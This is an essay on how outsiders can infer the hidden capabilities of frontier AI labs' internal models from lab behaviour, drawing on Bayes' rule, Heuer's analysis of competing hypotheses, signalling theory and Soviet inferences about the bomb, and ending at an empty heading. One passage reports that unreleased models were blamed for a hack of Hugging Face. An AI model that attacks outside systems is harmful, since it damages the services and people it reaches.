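# What outside observers can infer about frontier AI capabilities from how labs behave

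## What can outsiders see, and how should it change their estimates?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also have internal models, which their staff can use and the public cannot. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be released for months. More recently, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

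The products on sale therefore lag behind what the labs have, by varying amounts. Regulators, investors, rivals and reporters all want to know what the labs have not released. They also watch what the labs do, because the labs' own disclosures are less helpful than they used to be. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they publish about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to the Stanford figures in Axios' *We've been warned* (2026).

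Outsiders can see a fair amount, including whether a lab releases a model, delays it, or gives it only to chosen users. In June 2026, OpenAI reportedly put off the general release of GPT-5.6 and began with a small group of testers (Wright, 2026, *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*). Hiring is visible too. The same month, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, announced a move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, which Axios' *AI+* (2026) covered as one of a flurry of departures. Changes in security sometimes become public. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its development and release of new models, citing concerns about security and alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). Executives also make forecasts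 and give warnings. Financial documents reveal some spending. The filing for SpaceX's share sale showed computing operations on what Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* (2026) described as the scale of an AI infrastructure giant.

### Capability, danger and belief

An observer who sees one of these actions may want to know what a model can do, how dangerous it is, or what the lab believes about it. People often treat these questions as the same, but an action that is good evidence on one can be poor evidence on another.

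Capability is what a model achieves when given a task. Danger depends on capability, the model's tendencies, the safeguards around it and who has access. A model that only proves theorems may be very capable and fairly harmless, while a weaker model that is good at breaking into computers could do real damage. The lab's beliefs about its model can be wrong, because staff can overlook an ability that their tests do not cover or be alarmed by one odd result.

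*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described many employees who no longer think the companies can safely release their internal models. Talking to a reporter about an employer's secret products is risky, so it is decent evidence that the worry is sincere and fairly widespread, though weaker evidence that it is correct. The staff have seen internal tests that outsiders have not, which gives their opinion some weight. But they have mostly seen the same tests and talked to the same colleagues, so their opinions are far from independent, and worried employees are presumably more likely to talk than contented ones. The insiders also disagreed, with some thinking researchers could fix the problem and others wanting the companies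 to stop training new models.

Outsiders also have some facts to weigh alongside the belief. The Riemann proof is direct evidence of capability, and anyone can check it. Mills cites the hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, as evidence of danger and attributes it to unreleased models. The hack shows that some internal models have done harm, but it leaves open whether better safeguards would make their successors fit for release. Outsiders have little evidence on that question beyond the employees' opinion.

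An observer who describes what a lab believes should also specify whether this is the view of the chief executive, the safety team or an official document. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems", matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this as the prediction of the company and of two named leaders, and warns that most employees do not necessarily share it.

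### How much one observation should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

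P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has made a large leap, well beyond the usual step from one model to the next. The lab then withholds its new model. The observer guesses that a lab would do this with probability 0.6 if it had made such a leap and 0.2 if it had not. (All the numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them.) The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75 and the probability from 20% to 43%. This is a substantial change, but a leap is still less likely than not.

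Most of the argument in real cases is about the 0.2. Observers find it easy to imagine why a lab with a startling model would hold it back, and they spend much less effort on how often a lab with an ordinary model would do the same. Say the industry is short of compute, the specialised computing power that models run on, so that labs often withhold models they cannot afford to serve. If that raises the probability of withholding without a leap from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and the estimate goes from 20% to only 23%. (A shortage would probably make a lab with a leap hold back more often too. Put that probability at 0.75 instead of 0.6 and the ratio is 1.5, the estimate 27%. The picture hardly changes.)

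The shortage is a confounder, meaning another cause that could produce the same behaviour. Confounders are common in real cases. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model available only to selected users. *Government control of AI has begun*, published by Transformer and drawing on the Wall Street Journal, gave two apparent reasons. The White House feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers as well as the government. An outsider who knew only that access stayed narrow could not have told how much each reason contributed.

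OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is harder to interpret. Wright reports that it followed a request from the offices of the National Cyber Director and of science policy. Officials may have made the request because of what they had learned about the model's abilities, in which case the delay is still some evidence of what the model can do. That evidence is weaker if they would have made the same request for any new model.

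A lab's decision to withhold a model is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous than that the lab believes it is. Suppose a lab withholds a model with probability 0.6 if it believes the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it does not. The likelihood ratio for the lab's belief is then 3. Suppose also that the lab believes a model is dangerous 80% of the time when it is and 30% of the time when it is not. It then withholds a dangerous model with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 and a harmless one with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the likelihood ratio for actual danger is 0.52/0.32, or about 1.6. By Bayes' rule, an observer who initially put the chance of danger at 20% should raise it to about 29%. Using the ratio of 3 would give 43%, which is correct only if the lab is never wrong.

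### Counting the same evidence twice

Observers usually use more than one signal. If two signals each have a ratio of 3 and are independent, the starting odds of 0.25 become 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. Independence here means that, once someone knows whether the lab has made the leap, learning of one signal doesn't help them predict the other.

Signals often overlap, so a second one may add little or nothing to the estimate. Suppose a lab postpones a launch and cancels the advertising for it. Both follow from one decision, so an observer who knows about the postponement already expects the cancellation. The cancellation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the estimate stays at about 43%. If the overlap is only partial and the later signal has a ratio of 1.5 given what the observer already knows, the estimate rises to 53%. Two signals can both count in full if their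 only common cause is the capability leap itself, but any other shared cause makes them overlap.

Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) traced how rumours about AI models spread on X. An account called "leo", with about 34,000 followers and a record of reliable leaks, posts a claim. "Chubby", an AI news account with more than 130,000 followers, repeats it. A writer, investor or chief executive then speculates about Chubby's post, and soon the claim seems to be everywhere. A reader who has seen it on three accounts still has only one piece of evidence, about as reliable as leo's past leaks. Claims can also start to sound more certain as they spread. In August 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Within about a day, AI news accounts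 were repeating this with siren emojis.

### What gets noticed, and what silence means

People notice striking events and forget dull ones, which makes signals seem more informative than they are. Suppose an observer follows twenty indicators of a lab's activity, such as job advertisements, executives' posts and odd behaviour in the product, and each has a 10% chance of looking strange in a month when nothing has happened. If they vary independently, the chance that at least one looks strange in such a month is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. "Something strange happened at the lab this month" therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.88, about 1.14, which would raise a 20% estimate to no more than 22%. A post that describes the one strange indicator and omits the nineteen normal ones will make the evidence look much stronger. In an extreme case reported by Axios, an OpenAI employee's post about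 Codex, the company's coding tool, led some people to use numerology to work out when the next model would arrive.

Before relying on an indicator, observers need to know how it behaves when nothing unusual is happening. Reworr, a researcher at Palisade Research, tried to check this on a small scale in *Predicting AI releases through side channels*. OpenAI gives its red team, the people who test a model for safety and robustness, access some weeks before launch, and Reworr guessed that busy testers would post less. Reworr took about 30 names from OpenAI's published model documentation, collected their Twitter timelines and looked at activity around known release dates. Activity dipped slightly before launches, but the dip was too weak to rely on. Reworr had few accounts and limited access to the data, so the result does not rule out a real effect. Even a strong effect would only have helped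 predict when a model was coming, not what it could do.

A commenter under the post likened the method to the "pizza meter", the belief that a surge of pizza deliveries near the Pentagon and other government buildings precedes a crisis. On 1 August 1990, the CIA ordered 21 pizzas, a one-night record for the local Domino's franchisee, and Iraq invaded Kuwait the next day. The White House also ordered heavily when the Lewinsky scandal broke. But Zenobia Homan, a security researcher at King's College London, has asked, "When else do spikes occur?" Without an answer, nobody can estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a spike when there is no crisis.

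A normal release is also evidence, and the same calculation applies. In the example above, a lab withholds a model with probability 0.6 after a leap and 0.2 otherwise, so it releases one with probability 0.4 after a leap and 0.8 otherwise. The likelihood ratio for a normal release is 0.5, which should lower the estimated probability of a leap from 20% to 11%. Anyone who raises their estimate when a lab holds a model back has to lower it when a model comes out on schedule, but commentators on the labs do this much less often.

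Other silences are almost no evidence, because outsiders would probably have heard nothing either way. Suppose that news of a real leap would leak with probability 0.05, and that a false rumour would arise with probability 0.01 if there were no leap. Hearing such news would raise an estimate of 20% to 56%, since the likelihood ratio is 5. Hearing nothing has a ratio of 0.95/0.99, which would lower the estimate only to 19%.

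An analyst about to write that there is no evidence of something should first ask whether, if it were true, there would realistically be evidence to see. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence agencies had reported no indication that it would do so in the near term. But India had a motive to hide its preparations, since foreign governments would have pressed it to stop. Richards Heuer, who wrote about analytical method for the CIA, argues in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), that the agencies confused an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one.

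### Setting the explanations against each other

The chapter offers a practical procedure for cases like these, where several explanations compete and no one has good numbers. Heuer based it on the psychology of judgement, in a book that grew out of articles he wrote for internal CIA use between 1978 and 1986. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, still calls Heuer's work widely influential. Heuer says analysts usually pick the explanation that seems most likely, look for evidence that fits it, and stop once they have found plenty, without considering other explanations that the same evidence fits.

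The procedure has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with people who see the matter differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including the analyst's own assumptions and anything that ought to be visible and is missing.
3. Draw up a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each hypothesis.
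4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary, and strike out evidence that fits them all equally well.
5. Go down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is the likeliest.
6. Check how far the conclusion rests on one or two items, and what would follow if those were wrong or someone had faked them.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
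8. Write down in advance what future events would change the conclusion.

The third step is the most important. Heuer gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness the patient has. Analysts who want more precision can ask, for each cell of the table, how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. A likelihood ratio uses the same probabilities, so the procedure is in effect a rough version of Bayes' rule for analysts who do not trust their numerical estimates.

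Users' complaints in spring 2026 that Claude had got worse show why observers should discard evidence that fits competing explanations equally well. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that some suspected a compute shortage, while another theory was that users' expectations had risen. Anthropic confirmed that it had changed how much reasoning its coding tool did by default, but denied that compute constraints or Mythos had anything to do with it. The change explains why answers got shallower, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic was short of compute, because a company that thought its users preferred speed would have made the same change as one with a shortage.

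The lull of August 2026 is a fuller example. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote that the race at the frontier seemed to have been under a caution flag for some weeks, and mentioned a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release. OpenAI cited security and alignment in the announcement that Harrison Dupré covered. A month later, Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested a commercial reason for the labs' talk of slowing down, which is that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. The lull could also have been an ordinary gap between launches. The entries below are rough judgements meant to show the method.

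| Observation | Labs found dangers | Labs expected vetting | The race was bad business | Ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few frontier releases for some weeks | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| OpenAI cites security and alignment | fits | fits weakly | fits | fits poorly |
| OpenAI halts training as well as slowing release | fits | fits poorly | fits | fits poorly |

The lull itself fits every explanation equally well. OpenAI's stated reason is weak evidence against an ordinary gap, but a company with commercial motives would have been glad to give the same reason. The halt in training is the most useful evidence in the table, because a rule about vetting models before release gives a lab no obvious reason to stop training one. That leaves danger and commercial motives, and nothing in the table distinguishes between them. If OpenAI resumed training at full scale as soon as it had better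 safeguards, that would weaken the commercial explanation. The danger explanation would be weaker if OpenAI moved the computers over to serving paying customers and left them there.

The method has weaknesses. Counting the marks against each hypothesis ignores how likely it was to begin with, which matters here because ordinary gaps between launches are very common. A vague hypothesis can survive because no evidence could contradict it. The table can also count the same leak twice, in separate rows. Heuer calls the count only a rough ranking and doesn't promise correct answers. His claim that the procedure would have raised the alarm about India is plausible, but he made it after the tests, when everyone knew which hypothesis to put in the table.

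Heuer would keep deception on the list of hypotheses until a proper search had failed to support it, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. It belongs on the list for labs too, since they know that investors, rivals and governments are watching. During the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the White House split its pizza orders among several restaurants so that nobody would notice a large order. How far an observer can trust behaviour that a lab may have staged depends largely on how much it would cost to stage, a problem that signalling theory addresses.

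## When does the cost of an action make it credible?

The standard answer comes from a model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them, but can see their education, which applicants choose and pay for. Merely claiming to be productive achieves nothing, because every applicant wants to seem productive.

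Spence's example has two kinds of applicant, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. An amount of education y costs the less productive kind y and the more productive kind y/2, where costs include time and mental strain as well as money. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays accordingly. Applicants then get either exactly y* or none, because any other amount adds cost without raising pay. The less productive applicants choose none if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* is above 1. The more productive applicants choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* is below 2. So for any y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get education, and the employer's belief is correct.

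Economists call this a separating outcome: different types behave differently, so observers can tell them apart. In a pooling outcome they behave alike.

The education in this example can be pure waste. If the two kinds of applicant are equally common and nobody gets an education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With an education threshold of 1.5, the less productive get 1, and the more productive get 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them 1.25. Every applicant is worse off, although the employer now judges all of them correctly.

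This all depends on what Spence calls the critical assumption, that the signal costs more for those who lack the quality. If education cost everyone y/2, both kinds would get enough of it to meet a threshold of 1.5, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma, however expensive. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but may cost an honest one nothing.

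### Would the lab have done it anyway?

Suppose a lab retires a popular older product and hints that a far better model will replace it. Being believed is worth 4 to the lab. A capable lab loses only 2 by retiring the product, because the new model will win most of the customers back. A bluffing lab has no such model, so it loses 6. Retiring the product therefore leaves the capable lab ahead by 4 − 2 = 2 and would leave the bluffing lab behind by 6 − 4 = 2, so only the capable lab does it.

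If retiring the old product also saves either lab 3 in computing costs, the capable lab gains 5 and the bluffing lab gains 1. Both act, so observers learn nothing from the action. Acting still costs the bluffing lab 4 more than the capable one, but the saving makes the bluff worthwhile. Spence allows for such benefits in a footnote, which adds any other returns to education, such as enjoyment or status, to the wage.

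That result assumes that observers take the action at face value. If they know about the saving, they will be more sceptical, which makes bluffing less rewarding. Suppose being believed with probability p is worth 4p. A bluffing lab's net cost is 6 − 3 = 3, so bluffing is worthwhile only if observers who see the action put the chance that the lab is capable above 75%. If their initial estimate was already that high, every potential bluffer acts and observers still learn nothing from the action. If their initial estimate was 20%, only about one in twelve potential bluffers acts, and seeing the action raises the estimate to 75% instead of 100%. With a saving of more than 6, both labs would act even without an audience, and observers would learn nothing whatever their initial estimate.

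The size of the private benefit therefore matters a lot, and outsiders often have to guess it. The price of an action is a poor guide on its own. In 2025 Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, struck a deal with OpenAI worth up to $100 billion. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said the deal would make Nvidia both a major investor in OpenAI and its guaranteed supplier. When a supplier funds its own customer, the headline figure overstates what the customer is risking. A lab with mediocre prospects would also accept these terms if offered them.

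### Why cheap talk is sometimes informative

Many of the labs' statements are cheap talk, meaning that they cost the speaker nothing and nobody can check them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who hears a message about it and then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the fact lies. Claims that outsiders can check are covered by a different theory, voluntary disclosure.

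For example, suppose a model's capability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the lab wants outsiders to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. A lab whose model is at 0.5 would announce 0.6. Outsiders would learn to subtract 0.1, so the lab would announce 0.7, and soon outsiders could learn nothing from exact claims.

Vaguer claims can still be credible. Suppose the lab says only "modest" or "strong", and outsiders take these to mean below 0.3 and above 0.3. Their best guess is 0.15 after "modest" and 0.65 after "strong". A lab at 0.2 would like them to guess 0.3. The guess after "modest" is 0.15 too low for the lab and the guess after "strong" is 0.35 too high, so it truthfully says "modest". A lab at exactly 0.3 would like them to guess 0.4. Both guesses miss that by 0.25, so the lab has no preference between the two words.

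The lab is honest here because it doesn't want outsiders to overrate it by much. Real labs may sometimes have the same preference, for instance if an inflated reputation would attract regulators or customers whom the product would disappoint. If the lab wanted outsiders to overestimate it by 0.25 or more, they could learn nothing even from the two words. If it wanted only 0.05, it could credibly use three words. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. A lab that always gains from looking more capable, without limit, can't convey anything about its capability this way.

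A lab's statements can be more credible when exaggerating would damage its reputation. The job applicants in Spence's model are numerous and rarely look for work, so they have little reason to build a record of honesty. Frontier labs have more reason to build one, because they are few and make claims all the time. A lab that people catch exaggerating will find it harder to persuade them next time.

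### Four ways to pay for a promise

Political scientists have worked out how such delayed costs help make threats and promises credible. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two methods. Leaders can tie their hands, usually by committing themselves in front of a public that will punish them if they back down, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the model's reason for ruling out bluffing does not apply in all real cases.

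Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in two ways: when the sender pays, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. That gives four combinations. Suppose a lab promises not to release its next model until outside testers have cleared it. It could back the promise in any of these ways:

| Mechanism | When the lab pays | If it keeps the promise | Example |
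|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | It has still paid | It holds back its current model for three months and loses the sales |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | It signs contracts that give customers refunds if it releases the next model without clearance |
| Installment costs | Later | It still pays | It signs a binding contract to fund an outside inspector for five years |
| Reducible costs | Now | It gets some of the cost back | It builds a testing centre that makes the promised tests cheaper |

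Most real actions combine different types of cost. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 has good examples of reducible costs. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba, he said that the United States had evacuated the families of its staff at the Guantanamo base. The evacuation was a nuisance if nothing happened, but would reduce the loss of life in a war. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek notes that this was one of the key reports Khrushchev received just before he decided to write the 26 October letter proposing a settlement. Observers of AI labs can look for similar preparations, which would be a waste unless the lab meant to do what it said.

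Tying one's hands with a public promise is credible only to the extent that the promise is hard to escape. Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. In early 2026 it narrowed the conditions for doing so, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported. Anthropic now promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic judges its own lead, so it can now drop a delay without breaking its promise. The earlier promise may still have constrained Anthropic somewhat, since changing it drew unwelcome attention, but Anthropic was evidently willing to accept that. Governments may not be much more constrained by their public commitments. Quek cites a study of a dozen great-power crises by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found little evidence that fear of a domestic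 audience was crucial in any of them.

### Do people respond to the cost?

Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, which Quek set at random to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale running from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

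| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In the first three experiments, a small cost was no more convincing than none. The averages fell slightly, but chance could explain the drop. Fearon had conjectured something similar, that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. High costs did help, although for installment costs the difference between 0 and 10 could also be due to chance. Only reducible costs helped at both small and high levels. Quek tentatively suggests that people believe a threat when the sender can recover its money by carrying it out.

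Comparing one row with another is risky. All four groups in the first column read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their averages range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have changed opinion more than the costs did in every experiment but the last.

The experiments also measured only whether people believed the threat. Country X was hypothetical, so the results can't show whether they were right. Quek had earlier run signalling games with real incentives, in which players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs. This made the signal informative, but the players who received it gave way just as often without it. People can also make the opposite mistake and trust a signal that tells them little. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a threat that cost nothing found it credible.

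### Behaviour that was never meant as a message

Lab employees do many things without thinking about who might be watching. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can manipulate to create an impression, from indices, which observers trust because they think the actor can't easily manipulate them. Spence borrowed the terms from Jervis's 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* and used "index" for things an applicant can't change at will, such as age.

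Some animal displays work because they are hard to fake. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives the example of Thomson's gazelles, which jump high when they see a predator. A slow gazelle can't do this well, so the jump is good evidence of agility. The bright colours of poisonous frogs are easier to copy, and some harmless frogs have them. Rosenstock adds that being costly and being hard to fake are two views of the same thing, because both make the display not worthwhile for an animal that lacks the quality.

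An index becomes less informative once the actor knows that people are watching it. Suppose a lab's senior researchers skip conferences in 80% of the months after a capability leap and in 10% of other months. The likelihood ratio is 8, so seeing them stay away would raise an observer's estimate of the probability of a leap from 20% to 67%. If the lab learns that analysts are tracking this and wants to look advanced, it might keep its researchers at home in half of the ordinary months when they would have travelled. They would then skip conferences in 55% of ordinary months, the ratio would fall to about 1.5, and the same observation would raise the estimate from 20% to only 27%.

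A lab with something to hide would do the reverse. If it sends its researchers to conferences in half of the months when a leap would have kept them away, the chance that a leap keeps them away falls from 80% to 40%. Their absence is then still fairly good evidence of a leap, and raises the estimate from 20% to 50%. But their attendance is much less reassuring, because it now lowers the estimate only to 14% instead of 5%.

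Rosenstock connects this decay with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In a well-known story, British colonial officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred them. How quickly an index decays depends on how much it costs to manipulate. A lab can change its travel plans for almost nothing, but hiding a new data centre would be much harder.

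### Why the best may not bother

The pattern suggested so far, in which stronger types send stronger signals, can fail when observers have another source of information. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) showed this in *Too cool for school* and called the result countersignalling.

In their example, job applicants are worth 400, 700 or 900 to the employer, and the lowest and highest types are equally common. The middle and high types have good school grades, which they can mention for free, while low types who lie about their grades risk getting caught. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who praises the high types, criticises the low types and is equally likely to praise or criticise the middle ones.

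Suppose the interviewer assumes that only middle types mention their grades. A middle type who mentions them gets 700. One who keeps quiet gets 400 or 900 depending on the boss, or 650 on average, so mentioning them is better. A high type is sure of the boss's praise, and so gets 900 by keeping quiet but only 700 by mentioning grades. Low types also keep quiet, as long as lying costs them at least 300. The best and worst applicants then behave the same way, and only the boss's reference distinguishes them.

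The reference does not have to be perfect. If the boss gets the high and low types wrong a quarter of the time, a high type who keeps quiet can expect 712.5, which is still more than 700. Feltovich and colleagues ran an experiment in 1995 with two versions of such a game. Play began almost identically in both, but many high types learned to stop signalling in the version with the extra information, while almost none did in the other.

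A leading lab might likewise stop advertising its test scores if it expected customers' own trials to show how good its models are. A lab with poor scores would also keep quiet, so an observer needs other evidence, like the boss's reference, to tell whether a silent lab is ahead or behind.

### Sincere and insincere promises

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the theory to AI and gave examples of all four mechanisms: public commitments to test models (tied hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (installment costs) and investment in interpretable models (reducible costs). The same action can fit more than one category. A testing facility, for example, is a reducible cost if it makes the promised tests cheaper, as in the table above. The report's definition of a costly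 signal is also too narrow for its own list, because it covers only penalties for backing down, and the sender bears sunk and installment costs whether or not it backs down.

One of the report's case studies compared two companies. OpenAI had published a "system card", a document about a model's risks and testing, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a comparable product. The report treated the lost revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. (Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.)

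Whether the delay passes Spence's test depends on facts that outsiders lacked. A company that cared mainly about sales would have been reluctant to hold back a finished product, so waiting would be evidence of other priorities. But if Claude wasn't ready, or Anthropic couldn't have served many customers, the delay lost few sales and a purely commercial company would also have waited. The report warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may see costs differently from governments.

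Rosenstock is more sceptical about statements of principle. Suppose two developers announce the same ethical commitments, one sincerely and the other to please customers and regulators. Rosenstock argues that outsiders can't tell them apart because nobody can detect intentions. This is convincing about the announcement itself, which costs both developers the same. It seems too strong if it means that behaviour is never evidence of intentions, and Rosenstock does recommend looking for signals that are hard to fake. Rosenstock also points out that a company's principles can be useless for predicting what it will do even if the people who wrote them were entirely honest about their own aims.

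Yoder's work on states suggests that good intentions are especially hard to prove. A state that wants to look tough can often find a signal that a determined state loses nothing by sending, but one that wants to look peaceful usually has to make itself more vulnerable. Even sincere states therefore hesitate, which makes insincere ones harder to identify. A careful lab has a similar problem, because delaying a release lets less careful rivals gain ground. Yoder also argues that a rising state's cooperation is weak evidence of what it will do once it is powerful, because other states still constrain it. The same could be true of a lab that still depends on investors and the goodwill of regulators.

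### When the hidden fact is capability

Fearon, Quek, Yoder and the CSET report mainly address intentions. Spence, like Feltovich and colleagues, addresses ability, which is closer to what outsiders usually want to know about an internal model.

A lab can prove its abilities more easily than its intentions. Its intentions could change tomorrow, but a model that has solved a hard problem has shown that it can. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, is credible evidence of ability because a lab with a weak model could not have produced it. However, a strong lab can easily keep such a result quiet, so a demonstration shows the least that a lab's models can do and puts no upper limit on their abilities.

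Spence's job applicants all want to seem productive, but it is also less obvious which way a lab would want to mislead people. A lab may want investors and recruits to think its models are extraordinary, and regulators to think they are manageable. A public boast that impresses investors can also worry regulators, so it may be more informative than the same words in a private meeting with investors.

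In Spence's example, job applicants know what education costs them and respond correctly to that cost. A lab that sincerely overrates its model, however, may send a costly signal as readily as a lab that is right. Spence also notes that a signal of one ability need not be a signal of another, because the signal may cost less for those with more of the first ability but not for those with more of the second. Retiring an old product might show that its replacement is better at office work without showing anything about whether the replacement can break into computers.

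Withholding a model is a particularly unreliable signal of capability. Suppose three months of sales would earn a lab 10 with a very strong model and 2 with an ordinary one. A three-month delay then costs the lab with the strong model five times as much, whereas Spence's condition requires a signal to cost the stronger sender less. A lab with an ordinary model can withhold it, hint that it is too powerful to release, and lose very little. Observers need further evidence, such as a result that outsiders have checked, before treating a delay as a sign of great capability.

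## Which inferences about earlier secret programmes proved right?

Outsiders can rarely check their inferences about frontier labs, because most of the labs' secrets have not been revealed. Inferences about past weapons programmes and codes are easier to check, because governments have since revealed a good deal about them. In several cases, outsiders had already guessed the truth from what they could see.

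### The missing papers on fission

By early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own. He was right about the American project, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in *The New York Review of Books*.

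The silence was informative because Flyorov had good reason to expect papers. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, at the end of 1938, and physicists published about a hundred papers on it within a year. Flyorov himself had discovered with a colleague in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. American physicists were unlikely to have lost interest in such a subject all at once.

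The gap could still have had an innocent explanation. Foreign journals reached the Soviet Union late, and American physicists might have moved to other war work, as most Soviet physicists had in 1941 when their own nuclear research stopped. A reader could distinguish a general move to war work from secrecy about a bomb by checking whether papers on subjects unrelated to fission kept coming, because a general move would have reduced publication in every branch of physics. Flyorov was also far from neutral, since he had already been pressing colleagues and officials to restart nuclear research when he noticed the gap.

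The missing papers were evidence that physicists took the idea of a bomb seriously, but much weaker evidence that anyone could make one, and they couldn't show how far anyone had got. The physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to withhold results in early 1939, when a bomb was only a remote possibility, and American physicists started holding papers back in 1940, before their government had decided to build one. When Flyorov wrote his letter, the first American reactor was still eight months away. Germany had a secret project too, but Soviet scientists who went there at the end of the war, including Flyorov, found that it had not advanced very far, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

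Flyorov's letter may not have changed anything. According to the museum's account, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Meanwhile, Soviet spies had obtained the MAUD report, in which a British scientific committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. The report was far better evidence than a gap in the journals, although Beria, the head of the secret police, feared the British had planted it. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry* recounts that Stalin authorised new research in September 1942 but made it a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima.

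### The share price of lithium

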